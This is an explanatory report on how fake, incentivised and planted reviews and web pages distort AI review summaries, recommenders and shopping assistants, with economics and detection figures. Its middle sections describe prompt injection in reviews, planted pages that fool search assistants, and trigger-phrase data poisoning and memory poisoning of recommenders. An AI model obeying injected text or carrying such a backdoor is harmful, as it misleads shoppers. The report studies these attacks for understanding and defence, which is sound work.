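# How reliable AI recommendations and review summaries are when their input is fake or manipulated

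## How user-written text becomes an AI summary or recommendation

Online shops, review sites and chatbots use language models to summarize customer reviews, rank products and answer questions about what to buy. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to a request. In shopping, much of the text it works from is written by customers reviewing products, sellers describing their own goods and people posting on forums. Most of them write in good faith, but some write in exchange for a refund, and some have never used the product.

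AI review summaries and recommendations are new but already common. Amazon added AI-written highlights of customer reviews to its product pages in 2023. By 2026, 45% of Americans were asking an AI assistant to recommend local businesses, up from 6% a year earlier, according to a BrightLocal survey cited in Boston 25 News' *Can you still trust a 4.7-star online rating?* (2026). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it with the transaction.

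Consider a cordless vacuum cleaner with 400 written reviews in an online shop. Ordinary buyers wrote 360 of them, and their ratings average 3.8 stars. The seller arranged the other 40, all with five stars. Of these, 25 are fake reviews, which do not report a real customer's own experience, whether a person or a model wrote them. The remaining 15 are incentivised reviews, which real buyers wrote in return for a refund they did not disclose. Input can also be altered, as when somebody swaps the brand name in a genuine forum post. The contamination share is the fraction of the texts a system reads that are fake, incentivised without disclosure, or altered. For a system that reads all 400 reviews, it is 40/400, or 10%.

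### Four systems, one set of reviews

A review summary is a short machine-written text, often with labelled themes, that condenses many reviews of one product or business. *Customer Review Summarization in Production with Large Language Models for e-Commerce Platforms* (Sahin, Eseoglu and colleagues) describes the system that Hepsiburada, a large Turkish online shop, runs for about 300,000 products. The software first checks whether a product has enough verified reviews from a set period. It then draws a sample, because many reviews say almost nothing about the product and the model can process only a limited amount of text. The sample keeps the original mix of star ratings but is more likely to include informative reviews, based on signs such as length and the number of "helpful" votes from other users.

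A language model writes the summary from that sample. Reviews of phones and laptops go to a stronger model, and reviews of books and decorations go to a cheaper one. Another model scores the draft against rules on length, tone, sentiment bias and forbidden topics such as shipping. A draft that scores too low goes back for rewriting up to three times, and if it still fails, the shop publishes nothing. The shopper sees a single paragraph, which Amazon accompanies with theme labels. A label is green if most mentions of that feature are positive and orange if most are negative, and tapping it shows the counts and some excerpts.

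Recommender systems decide which products to show a user, and in what order. Older ones treat each user and product as only an ID number and learn from who bought what. In an LLM-based recommender, a language model ranks the items from their text, the user's history, or both. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also describes a hybrid design, in which the language model only converts product descriptions into numerical representations and a conventional recommender does the ranking. The vacuum cleaner's reviews can enter the system during training, if their ratings and wording are in the training data, and during ranking, if they are part of the product text that the model uses to compare it with its rivals. The user sees the recommended products but usually not the text used to rank them.

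A search assistant is a chatbot that retrieves web pages and composes its answer from them. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, set the process out formally. A search engine S takes the user's question q and returns the K highest-ranking pages from the web W:

E = S(q; W) = {w₁, …, w_K}

The model receives the pages E together with the query q and generates a recommendation. If someone publishes a set of deceptive pages W_fake, the engine searches W ∪ W_fake and may return some of them among its K results. The model's input doesn't mark which pages are deceptive. In the vacuum cleaner example, the shop's 400 reviews may all be on one of ten pages, and the others may include a magazine test, a forum thread and pages from a few competing shops.

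ChatGPT bases its shopping results on product data from merchants and other providers, third-party content, and whatever the model generated before it searched, according to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. The user sees products with pictures, prices, labels such as "Budget-friendly", and sometimes a summary of reviews from public websites. OpenAI states that it does not verify those reviews or ratings. A slower mode spends some minutes on the web and returns a buyer's guide. In *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI says that it trained the model behind this mode to read trusted sites and that the mode avoids spammy ones, but it does not define a trusted site.

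A shopping agent chooses or buys the product for the user. Amazon says its assistant, which it renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and the wider web. Chain Store Age reports that the assistant can write a guide comparing features, prices and reviews. It can also place an order when an item falls to a target price, using the customer's default card and address, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel. A user of such an agent may never see a review. Sales through AI agents remain small. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier.

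### Where an outsider can write

The oldest way to manipulate the input is through customer accounts. Anyone who controls several can post ratings and reviews, and at a shop that samples reviews as Hepsiburada does, they could presumably also vote for the ones they want the model to read. Shops use filters to limit this. Amazon says its software checks links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history, and that its AI highlights use only reviews from verified purchases. Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* reports that the company blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025, but that figure doesn't include the fakes it missed. The purchase requirement also doesn't exclude real buyers who are rewarded for praise, such as the 15 people who bought the vacuum cleaner and took a refund for praising it.

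Sellers write their own product titles and descriptions. The wording can affect a recommender that reads this text to rank products, but not one that uses only identification numbers. Wang and colleagues count manipulated item text among the most prominent threats to recommenders that read text. In an item-text attack, the attacker rewrites a title or description so that the recommender ranks the product higher, without changing the recommender's training.

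Luo and Chen sort web pages by who controls publication: editorial pages, such as licensed media and brands' own sites; commercial pages, where only sellers can post and only in a fixed format; and user-generated pages, where any account holder can write freely without an editor's approval. In their product searches, most of them for Chinese-language queries, at least 23% of all result pages were user-generated, as were at least 52% of those in first position. A forum page ranks on the standing of its host site, but anyone can write its text. That makes it an easy place for a planted page, which is one that somebody publishes or alters so that a search assistant will read it and repeat its claims. Planting pages is a deceptive form of generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. Plenty of GEO is honest, such as the work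 described in The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026), where retailers tidy their online catalogues so that an agent can find prices and stock levels.

Training data is the least visible entry point for manipulation. Data poisoning means placing false or altered records in data that a system trains on or retrieves from. One form uses fake accounts with invented ratings. Another adds a trigger phrase to product descriptions during training, so that the recommender later favours any product with that phrase, regardless of the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues also describe attacks on agents' stored memory that create a lasting bias toward one product. A fake review can therefore influence both the model that reads it today and the next version trained on it, and deleting the review from the product page stops only the first effect.

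All of these routes can be used to promote a product or to demote a competitor's, for instance with invented complaints. In a ranked list the two overlap, because a product that moves up pushes others down. In a summary their effects can differ considerably, because ten invented reports of a burning smell may matter more to a shopper than ten invented compliments.

### Misreading, repeating and obeying

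These systems can give bad advice even when every review is genuine, because the model may misread the reviews. Sahin and colleagues compared four models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which human raters scored highest (9.31 out of 10), sometimes made a summary noticeably more positive or negative than the reviews. Partly for that reason, they chose GPT-4.1 (9.23) for their most valuable products. Language models that rank products also tend to favour those listed first, an effect that Wang and colleagues trace through several studies. Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Wahba attributes many of the wrong purchases to agents that misunderstood the shopper's preferences or did not know what to ask.

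A model may also pass on a falsehood when it reports its sources accurately. Suppose the 25 fake reviews praise the vacuum cleaner for running two hours on one charge, when it runs for 30 minutes. A summary saying that customers praise the battery would describe those reviews accurately but mislead the buyer. A single web page can cause the same failure in search assistants. Boston 25 News recounts that a BBC reporter put an invented claim about himself on his own website, and within a day several major AI tools were repeating it as fact.

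Developers test summaries for faithfulness, which some call factuality, a name that can suggest more protection than the test gives. Sahin and colleagues define factuality as making no claims that the source reviews do not support. Buyers want to know about the vacuum cleaner itself, and a faithful summary describes it accurately only if the reviews do. A summary that repeats the false claim of a two-hour battery will pass the test. The evaluation may even penalise a summary that omits the battery, because it also rewards coverage of the reviews' main points. Using a better model does not help, because a more faithful summariser reproduces the false claims more exactly.

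Honest buyers will complain about a bad battery even if arranged reviews praise it, and a faithful summary should then report the disagreement. This protects readers when the product is popular and the feature is much discussed, but less so when honest reviews are few or the arranged ones focus on something nobody else mentions. It also assumes that the summary weighs reviews evenly, and Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that Amazon's summaries do not. Where honest reviews are not enough, the remedy has to come from outside the text, either from an independent test of the product or from provenance, meaning verifiable information on who wrote a review, when, and whether they bought the item.

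A model can also fail by obeying text it retrieves. It receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of words, and it may treat a sentence in a review as an order. A hidden instruction, or prompt injection, is text inside a review, listing or page that addresses the model and tells it what to do. Some of the evidence comes from research on using language models to assess scientific papers. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers inserted manipulative text that human reviewers had not seen. It strongly influenced every system they tested, although one system detected it in 8 of 50 cases. Filters can look for instructions, but false praise need not contain any. Luo and Chen study only pages that contain no instructions and pass for ordinary user posts.

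### Measuring the change

Wang and colleagues define a recommender's robustness broadly, as consistent and reliable recommendations under disturbance, including accidental noise and changes in the data over time as well as deliberate attacks. For manipulated input, a narrower definition is enough. A system is robust if its output changes little at a given contamination share, meaning that d(T(X), T(X_ε)) is small, where T(X) is the output from clean texts X, X_ε is the texts after contamination at share ε, and d measures the difference between two outputs. This definition does not measure accuracy, because it compares a system's output only with that same system's output from clean texts, so a summariser that praised every product in the same words would be perfectly robust.

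The choice of output matters as much as the share of arranged reviews. In the vacuum cleaner's case, the 40 arranged reviews raise the average rating by ε × (5 − 3.8) = 0.12 stars, from 3.80 to 3.92, which few shoppers would notice. The same reviews can reverse a theme label that is decided by majority. If 45 ordinary buyers mention the noise, 20 favourably and 25 unfavourably, the label is negative. If ten of the arranged reviews also praise the quiet motor, the count becomes 30 to 25 and the label turns positive. The average and the majority label are both aggregation rules, which are procedures that turn many inputs into one output. In statistics, the breakdown point of such a rule is the smallest contamination share that can push its output arbitrarily far.

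The effort an outsider needs to plant a given share of the input can also differ. The seller had to arrange 40 reviews to reach 10% in the shop, but a single planted page makes up 10% of the input for a search assistant that reads ten pages. Luo and Chen find that such a page has far more effect at the top of the results than lower down.

To measure how fake or manipulated text affects a summary, researchers usually compare the summary's sentiment with and without that text. For recommenders, they measure the change in a product's rank or in its exposure, meaning how often users see it. Exposure is more informative, because a rise from 60th to 40th place makes no difference to a user who looks at only the first ten products.

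For search assistants, Luo and Chen use the fooled rate. They replace a real brand in the retrieved pages with an invented one, run every model on every product, and count a pairing as fooled when the invented name appears in the answer that the user sees:

fooled rate = |F| / (|M| × |P|)

Here F is the set of fooled pairings, M the set of models and P the set of products. A stricter version, the top-1 rate, counts only answers that put the invented product first. Altered pages are almost the only reason a model would name an invented brand, and none of the answers did so in 275 runs with unaltered pages. A model might recommend a real product anyway, so a test has to run the same question on clean pages too and count only the difference.

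## Fake reviews and what detection leaves in the data

AI review summaries and recommendations are based on the reviews that remain after a shop's filters have run. The share of those that are fake depends on how many fake reviews sellers arrange and how many the shop catches.

### How sellers buy five-star reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) sent research assistants into the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit fake reviewers. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 active groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. The membership figures count some people more than once because sellers and reviewers join several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

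A seller posts a picture of the product in the group, and an interested member arranges the deal by private message. The member pays the full price on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the money through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a cash payment, averaging $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers with American accounts and a record of earlier reviews, and encouraged them to write at length and add photos. Because the reviewer did buy the product, Amazon marks the review as a "Verified Purchase", which doesn't show that the seller refunded the money.

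He and colleagues call all of these reviews fake because the refund depends on a five-star rating and the reviewer does not disclose it. Many of these reviewers have not used the product or even opened the box, so their reviews are also fake in the narrow sense that they describe no real use. Someone who used the vacuum cleaner and took the refund has written an undisclosed incentivised review. Amazon has at times allowed sellers to give away or discount products in exchange for reviews, provided that reviewers could choose any rating and disclosed the gift or discount.

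Buying a review costs the seller less than the refund suggests, because Amazon passes most of the purchase price back to the seller. The seller loses the cost of making the product, plus taxes and fees. Let P be the price, λ the seller's gross margin as a fraction of that price, τ the sales tax, F the PayPal fee and c Amazon's commission. Without a cash payment, one review costs:

P(1 − λ + τ + F + c)

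An extra sale to an ordinary customer earns P(λ − c). Dividing the cost by these earnings gives the number of extra sales that pay for one review:

Q = (1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

He and colleagues set the tax at 6.56%, the PayPal fee at 2.9% and the commission at 8%. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, its margin is 40% and the seller recovers the cost of one bought review after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. At a margin of about 63%, one extra sale is enough. Buying reviews is therefore most profitable for products with a high markup. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, but the researchers did not see Amazon ban sellers for buying reviews or lower their products in its search results.

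Fake reviews are also arranged outside Facebook. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes specialised websites that coordinate individual reviewers or bots, and businesses that buy positive reviews on Google as well as Amazon. Amazon told Retail Dive that it also searches encrypted chats for review brokers, who sell or solicit fake reviews. Some brokers now use generative AI to write reviews in bulk.

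### What the reviews do for a seller

He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Only 94 of these products were in their first month on Amazon when their sellers recruited reviewers. Most of the 1,500 already had good ratings, and half had at least 45 reviews. Their average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products.

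After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The gain in rating faded within two to four weeks, but the products kept a better position in search results for longer. Sales also rose, but sellers often cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so the increase could have had other causes. To separate the causes, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted many reviews. Products whose sellers had recruited just before the deletions missed the usual boost in positive reviews but were otherwise similar to the rest. Comparing the groups showed that the bought reviews did raise sales.

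Some economic models predict that fake reviews do buyers little harm. Sellers of good products gain the most from them, because early customers come back or recommend the product, so fake praise works much like advertising. The Amazon data mostly contradict this. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. The increase was steepest for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, where fake reviews could most plausibly have been a harmless head start. The one-star reviews focused on product quality. A summary written during the campaign would have included the praise but not most of these complaints, which came later.

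### Fake one-star reviews

Posting fake reviews to hurt a competitor may not always work. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) examined the 40,570 apps that reached the top 1,500 of Apple's App Store in China between November 2018 and October 2019, along with their 58 million reviews. Apple filtered out about 10% of the reviews. With the help of a language model, they classified 86% of those as manipulated, then compared each app's number of manipulated reviews with its sales rank.

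When the number of manipulated five-star reviews doubled, an app ranked 11.1% (82 places) higher within a week. When manipulated one-star reviews doubled, it also ranked higher, by 9.2% (68 places). Gu and colleagues suggest that users recognised and ignored the negative fakes, whose wording differed more from genuine reviews. The extra reviews still made the app more visible. Both effects were weaker for paid apps and for apps other than games. After about a month, the effect turned negative as Apple removed the reviews, and the distortion could take up to six months to disappear.

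The evidence is observational, and the pattern has other possible explanations. An app that is already climbing the chart may attract more attacks from rivals, which would also link fake one-star reviews with a rising rank. If reviewers have to download an app before they can rate it, those downloads may raise its rank. The manipulated group also includes only reviews that Apple caught, so the ones Apple missed remain among the supposedly genuine reviews in the comparison.

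The finding may not apply to physical goods. To attack a rival's vacuum cleaner with a verified review, someone has to buy the vacuum cleaner from the rival at full price, which is why He and colleagues expect fake negative reviews to be rare on Amazon. Fake one-star reviews could also do more harm in an AI summary than they did in the App Store. Gu and colleagues' explanation depends on people dismissing the fake complaints, but a model that treats them as real would repeat them.

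### How many fake reviews there are

Most public figures on fake reviews come from the platforms, which count what they remove. Trustpilot (2026), a site where customers review businesses, reports that it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million submitted, up from 7% in 2024. It attributes the rise in removals to its own growth and to better detection, so the increase does not show that fakes became more common. Automated tools made 91% of the 2025 removals, and a team of more than 200 specialists made the rest.

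Nobody can work out how many reviews are fake from a removal rate alone, because that also requires knowing how many fakes the filter misses. Suppose Trustpilot removes 11% of submitted reviews, all of them fake. If it catches 90% of fakes, about 12% of submissions were fake, and 1.4% of the reviews left on the site still are. If it catches only half, 22% of submissions were fake, and so are 12% of the reviews left on the site. For a model that reads the site, the share of fake reviews would be about nine times as high in the second case.

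*New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google published more than 1 billion reviews in 2025 and blocked or removed over 292 million for breaking its policies. The blocked or removed reviews, which include more than fakes, were roughly a fifth of the combined number. Amazon's counts cover suspected fakes that it blocked before publication. The company reported more than 250 million for 2023, more than 275 million for 2024, and "hundreds of millions" for 2025. Amazon did not state how many reviews customers submitted, so the percentage it blocked cannot be calculated from these counts.

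Estimates from outside the platforms are scarcer. A 2023 study by the UK Department for Business and Trade found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake (cited in Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*). Gu and colleagues' figures imply that manipulated reviews that Apple caught made up about 8.6% of all reviews in their sample. The two numbers are close, but the British figure is an estimate of the fakes on display, while the Chinese one is a count of the fakes that a filter found.

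### Reviews written by language models

Language models can now write fake reviews, so a seller no longer needs a person to write each one. Meng and colleagues tested whether people and language models could tell generated reviews from real ones. They took 25 genuine reviews from a random sample of 1,000 home and kitchen reviews on Amazon. They also measured how customers write, including how often they misspell words, use slang or mix praise with criticism. They then instructed OpenAI's o1 model to write 25 reviews that used real product information and followed those habits. No measured feature differed significantly between the two sets, although samples this small could miss a fairly large difference.

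The researchers recruited a sample of British adults that matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, and 288 completed the test. Each participant judged all 50 reviews in random order and rated their confidence. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised 65.8% of the genuine reviews but only 35.8% of the generated ones. Their confidence averaged 67 out of 100, but more confident participants were no more accurate, and neither were those more familiar with language models. Younger participants did slightly better.

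Star ratings explain many of the errors. Participants distrusted enthusiastic reviews, whether genuine or generated, so they were more likely to catch a generated five-star review but also more likely to reject a genuine one. Generated complaints often passed as real. On the App Store, by contrast, Gu and colleagues thought users could spot negative fakes by their wording. Those reviews date from 2018 and 2019, before this kind of writing tool was available. If models now write complaints the way ordinary customers do, readers may no longer have the clue that made the App Store attacks fail.

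Meng and colleagues then gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models, three times each. On average, the models detected about 9% of the generated reviews. Grok-3 labelled every review real. o1, which had generated the fake reviews, identified about 1% of them. DeepSeek-R1 detected the most, 31%, but it also misclassified most of the genuine reviews. The published accuracy figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3 do not match the separate results for real and generated reviews, but neither model performed better than chance by either set of figures.

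These models date from early 2025 and were given one general instruction, with no training for the task. Newer models may detect more fakes, but they may also write fakes that are harder to detect. The test also left out everything a platform knows about the reviewer. It therefore shows how little can be inferred from one short text, but is weaker evidence about platforms that can also check the account.

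### What filters look for

Text classifiers classify a review by its wording. Many measure features such as length, sentiment, topic and grammar. Others are language models fine-tuned on examples labeled "real" or "fake". Accuracy varies widely between tests. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a fine-tuned model performed well on generated reviews that people struggled to identify. They also cite studies in which detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. A classifier that does well on the kind of fake in its training examples can still miss new kinds.

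The labels are also a problem because researchers rarely know for certain which reviews are fake. Some label reviews as fake if the platform removed them. A classifier trained on those labels learns to reproduce the platform's filtering decisions, and its measured accuracy doesn't show how well it detects fakes that the filter missed. Wang and colleagues describe a related weakness in older defences for recommenders, which depend on assumptions about what fraud looks like or on labelled examples of it.

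Sellers can defeat a text classifier by changing how reviews are written, and they already ask recruits for long, detailed ones. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not reliably separate fake reviews from honest ones, because an honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a review and a paid reviewer may write every word by hand. Some developers add a watermark to a model's output, which is a hidden statistical pattern that software can recognise. Meng and colleagues report that current watermarks do not work on texts as short as reviews.

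Account and timing signals show who posted a review, when, and what else that person has done. The British consumer organisation Which? found a business on Trustpilot with a 4.9-star score from 974 reviews, where 91% of the five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed any other business. Trustpilot already had a warning on the business for misleading behaviour, and said after the investigation that it had removed suspected fakes. The pattern is suspicious only because the share is so high. More than 23 million people wrote their first Trustpilot review in 2025, and these made up about a third of all submissions, so a filter that rejected every first review would remove many honest ones.

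A sudden rise in reviews can reveal a fake review campaign. In He and colleagues' data, new reviews nearly doubled within about a week. According to Samantaray, when Google detects a burst of spam reviews for a business, it removes the fakes, pauses new reviews and tells visitors why. Genuine reviews can also come in bursts, for instance after a price cut or an advertising campaign, and sellers who buy reviews often cut prices and advertise at the same time. Sellers also try to avoid detection by recruiting people with established accounts and asking them to wait before posting.

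Language models can help with account signals as well. Wang and colleagues describe LoRec, a method in which a language model estimates how likely each user of a recommender is to be fraudulent. The recommender then gives suspicious users less weight during training. Because the language model has general knowledge, it can recognise some kinds of fraud missing from its examples.

A reviewer-product network links each account to the products it has reviewed. If two unrelated people each review 20 products from a catalogue of 100,000 equally popular ones, they will have on average 20 × 20 / 100,000 = 0.004 products in common. If two accounts share five obscure products, a common recruiter is a more likely explanation than chance. Real catalogues have bestsellers that thousands of people review, so a filter has to give shared bestsellers less weight. Amazon checks for such links and told Retail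 Dive that it looks at how the activity fits together behind the scenes. Its totals of blocked reviews do not show how often these links identify the right accounts.

A network of reviewers helps detect fake reviews only after the same accounts have posted them for several products, and by then the first campaigns may be over. Large groups make detection harder, because a seller who needs 40 reviews can draw them from 16,000 members, few of whom need to have worked together before. The members' ordinary purchases also connect them to thousands of honest customers.

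The best outside measure of a working filter is what it deletes, which reflects all of these signals together. By the end of their data collection, He and colleagues found that Amazon had deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook, compared with 23% on other products. The deleted reviews tended to be longer and have more photos, which usually make a review look trustworthy, so Amazon was probably using more than the wording. The difference suggests that Amazon was targeting the right products, but outsiders can't calculate a detection rate from it because they don't know how many of the reviews on those products were paid for.

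Amazon often deleted reviews after the benefit to the seller had passed. On average, it deleted them more than 100 days after posting (the median was 53 days), while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. These data are from 2020 and early 2021. Amazon now says its systems analyse thousands of data points before a review appears in the shop. Outsiders cannot see the reviews it blocks at that stage, so they cannot repeat He and colleagues' measurement on those reviews.

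### Why refunded buyers are hard to find

Suppose a woman buys the cordless vacuum cleaner, uses it for two weeks and quite likes it. She would have given it four stars and mentioned that the battery runs down quickly. But the seller has promised her a refund for a five-star review, so she gives it five stars and doesn't mention the battery, though everything she writes about the suction and weight is true.

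Some recruited reviewers buy a product, use it and review it in exchange for a refund from the seller. The text of such a review gives a classifier little evidence, because the reviewer describes real use in her own words. Her account may be years old and belong to one person, and she may post at an ordinary interval after the purchase. If this is her first refund, she also hasn't reviewed the same unusual set of products as other recruits. Her agreement with the seller and the PayPal payment would expose her, but neither is on Amazon. Sherry He and colleagues had to go to Facebook to find the products in their study. Even there, a recruitment post identifies the product but not which of its reviewers were paid.

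Filters therefore work best against crude fakes, such as invented accounts that post in a burst, and worst against real buyers who are secretly paid, like those the Facebook groups supply. Stricter rules on text or accounts would catch a few more of these buyers, but would also remove more of the honest customers who look exactly like them.

### How much contamination remains

Suppose 40 of a product's 100 reviews are fake. A filter that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly removes 5% of the genuine reviews leaves 8 fake reviews and 57 genuine ones, so 12% of the remaining reviews are fake. If the filter catches only 30% of the fakes, 28 of the 85 remaining reviews are fake, or 33%.

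In general, let ε be the contamination share before filtering, r the fraction of fakes that the filter removes, and s the fraction of genuine reviews that it removes by mistake. The share after filtering is:

ε′ = ε(1 − r) / [ε(1 − r) + (1 − ε)(1 − s)]

Filtering multiplies the number of fakes per genuine review by (1 − r)/(1 − s), so it reduces contamination only if it removes a larger fraction of the fakes (r) than of the genuine reviews (s). The table applies the formula to the invented filters and to the error rates that Meng and colleagues measured, as if a shop had used their participants or models to screen the 100 reviews.

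| Who or what filters | Fakes removed | Genuine reviews removed | Fakes left | Genuine reviews left | Contamination share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Strong invented filter | 80% | 5% | 8 | 57 | 12% |
| Weak invented filter | 30% | 5% | 28 | 57 | 33% |
| People, at the rates in Meng and colleagues | 36% | 34% | 26 | 39 | 39% |
| Average of seven models, same test | 9% | 17% | 36 | 50 | 42% |

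Human screening would have removed 35 reviews but barely changed the share of generated reviews among those left. Screening by the models would have removed 14 and slightly raised that share, because they rejected genuine reviews more often than generated ones. A platform that counted only removals could report both as successes.

If every fake review gives five stars and the genuine reviews average three, the product's average rating is 3.8 stars without a filter. It falls to 3.66 with the weak filter and 3.25 with the strong one.

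Even the strong filter looks less effective if some of the 40 fake reviews come from refunded buyers. If 15 of them do, and the filter catches none of those but still catches 80% of the other 25, it leaves 5 ordinary fakes and 15 refunded reviews among the 77 that remain. This raises the share of fakes from 12% to 26%. The remaining fakes are also the ones that most resemble honest reviews, so a second filter of the same kind would remove few of them.

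Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the strong filter eventually catches 32 of the original 40 fakes, but takes seven weeks to remove half of those 32. A summary written before then would draw on 81 reviews, of which 24 (30%) were fake. This assumes the filter had already removed all the genuine reviews it would mistake for fakes. Deleting the other 16 later would immediately remove their effect on the star average, but the summary would keep their claims until the shop generated a new one.

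## Why theme-based review summaries give fake reviews extra weight

An average star rating gives every review equal weight, but a summary built from common themes mainly reflects the reviews that mention those themes. Zhai and Ching argue that fake reviews mention them more often than honest ones do, so fake reviews that get past a shop's filters would carry extra weight in the summary.

### From reviews to themes to a paragraph

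AWS's *Going beyond AI assistants* (2025), a post from Amazon's cloud computing division, describes how Amazon produces its review highlights. Conventional machine-learning models pick out keywords and judge the sentiment around them, and a small language model then writes the paragraph. Amazon receives more than 200 million reviews and ratings a year, and splitting the work this way costs less than using a language model for all of it. The system processes reviews in batches, stores the results, and updates them as new reviews arrive without reprocessing the old ones. The post does not explain what happens to a stored summary when Amazon later deletes a review.

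Zhai and Ching describe the same process in more detail. The software first extracts the keywords that reviewers mention most often, such as "suction" or "battery life", and the product page shows up to eight of them. For each keyword, the software collects the reviews that mention it, marks each mention as positive or negative, and combines the marks into a positive, neutral or negative label. The language model then turns the labeled keywords into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the keywords has no effect on the labels or the paragraph.

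That last point is Zhai and Ching's inference. The AWS post confirms which models do which job but doesn't state that Amazon leaves out reviews without a common theme. Amazon says the highlights cover features and sentiment "frequently mentioned across written reviews", which is consistent with the inference but doesn't confirm it.

### Why a bought review is more likely to count

Someone who gets a refund for praising a vacuum cleaner they have barely used will probably write that it is powerful, light, quiet and good value. Many other people recruited this way will write the same. An honest buyer may write that it gets dog hair off the stairs but that the charger doesn't fit behind the sofa. Few other reviews will mention the sofa, so that detail never becomes a theme.

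A small invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the summary displays four themes. Each bought review mentions three merits from a list of eight that includes those four. Each honest review makes two points from a list of 20 that also includes them. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that a review mentions at least one displayed theme is:

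bought: 1 − C(4, 3)/C(8, 3) = 1 − 4/56 ≈ 93%

honest: 1 − C(16, 2)/C(20, 2) = 1 − 120/190 ≈ 37%

If the honest buyers also made three points each, their figure would rise to only 51%. Longer reviews are more likely to count, but the narrow choice of topics matters more in this example.

Fake and honest reviews differ much less in real Amazon data. Zhai and Ching compared them using an archive of reviews that Brett Hollenbeck, who co-wrote *The Market for Fake Reviews*, compiled from earlier studies. They classed a review as fake if it gave five stars, earlier research had found that the product's seller bought reviews, and other research had identified the reviewer as fake. The fake reviews averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the rest and 40 for honest five-star reviews. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the sentiment of their wording 4.66 out of 5, slightly above the 4.57 for honest five-star reviews.

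The fake reviews also resembled each other more than the honest ones did. On a standard similarity score where identical texts get 1, pairs of fake reviews of the same product averaged 0.20, compared with 0.17 for pairs of honest ones. To test whether this similarity would get more fake reviews into a summary, the researchers ran a clustering program that groups reviews with common themes and discards those that fit no group. It kept 50.35% of the fake reviews and 41.74% of the honest ones.

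### The effective share of fake reviews

These two percentages make it possible to estimate how much influence the fake reviews have. Let f be the share of fake reviews among those the system reads, c_F the fraction of fake reviews that mention a common theme, and c_A the same fraction for authentic reviews. Among the reviews that actually count, the share of fakes is:

f·c_F / (f·c_F + (1 − f)·c_A)

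According to Fortune (2023), press reports put the share of fake reviews on Amazon between 15% and 40%. Given the clustering results, selecting themes raises a 33% share to about 37%, because it multiplies the number of fakes per honest review by c_F/c_A, here about 1.2. This works like the filter in the previous section, but in reverse. If a filter lowers the share of fakes from 40% to 33%, selecting themes then restores about four of the seven percentage points removed.

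Both percentages come from the researchers' own clustering, not Amazon's system, and they depend on the method. With a different model for comparing texts, the program kept 67% of the fake reviews and 63% of the honest ones, which would raise a 33% share of fake reviews only to 34%. In that version, fake reviews were not significantly more likely to be kept than honest five-star reviews.

Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a preliminary draft from April, came closer to Amazon's system by using the keywords that Amazon displayed for each product. They counted how many of these each archived review mentioned. Fake reviews mentioned 0.40 keywords on average and honest ones 0.21. Length explains only part of this difference, because the fake reviews were about 25% longer but mentioned 90% more keywords. Fake reviews also mentioned more of the keywords produced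 by two open-source programs, BERTopic and Top2Vec. The table applies the formula to each pair of results. For keyword counts, the result is the fake reviews' share of all mentions, because one review can mention several keywords.

| How the researchers measured it | Fake reviews | Honest reviews | A 10% share becomes | A 33% share becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, main version | 50% | 42% | 12% | 37% |
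| Clustering, different text model | 67% | 63% | 11% | 34% |
| Keywords per review, from BERTopic | 0.71 | 0.53 | 13% | 40% |
| Keywords per review, from Top2Vec | 0.18 | 0.10 | 16% | 47% |
| Keywords per review, from Amazon's pages | 0.40 | 0.21 | 17% | 48% |

Every version gives fake reviews extra weight, but the increase for a 33% share ranges from 1 to 15 percentage points. Even the last row relies on the researchers' own matching to decide whether a review mentions a keyword. The keywords also date from September 2025, years after many of the reviews.

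Another weakness of the formula is that c_F and c_A may depend on f. In the archive behind the January results, fake reviews made up 68% of an average product's reviews, so the common themes were largely those of the fakes. Three bought reviews among 100 might not form a theme. But the April draft uses a subset in which fakes average 18%, and its gap is wider, so the effect does not seem to require a large majority of fakes.

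### Amazon's own summaries

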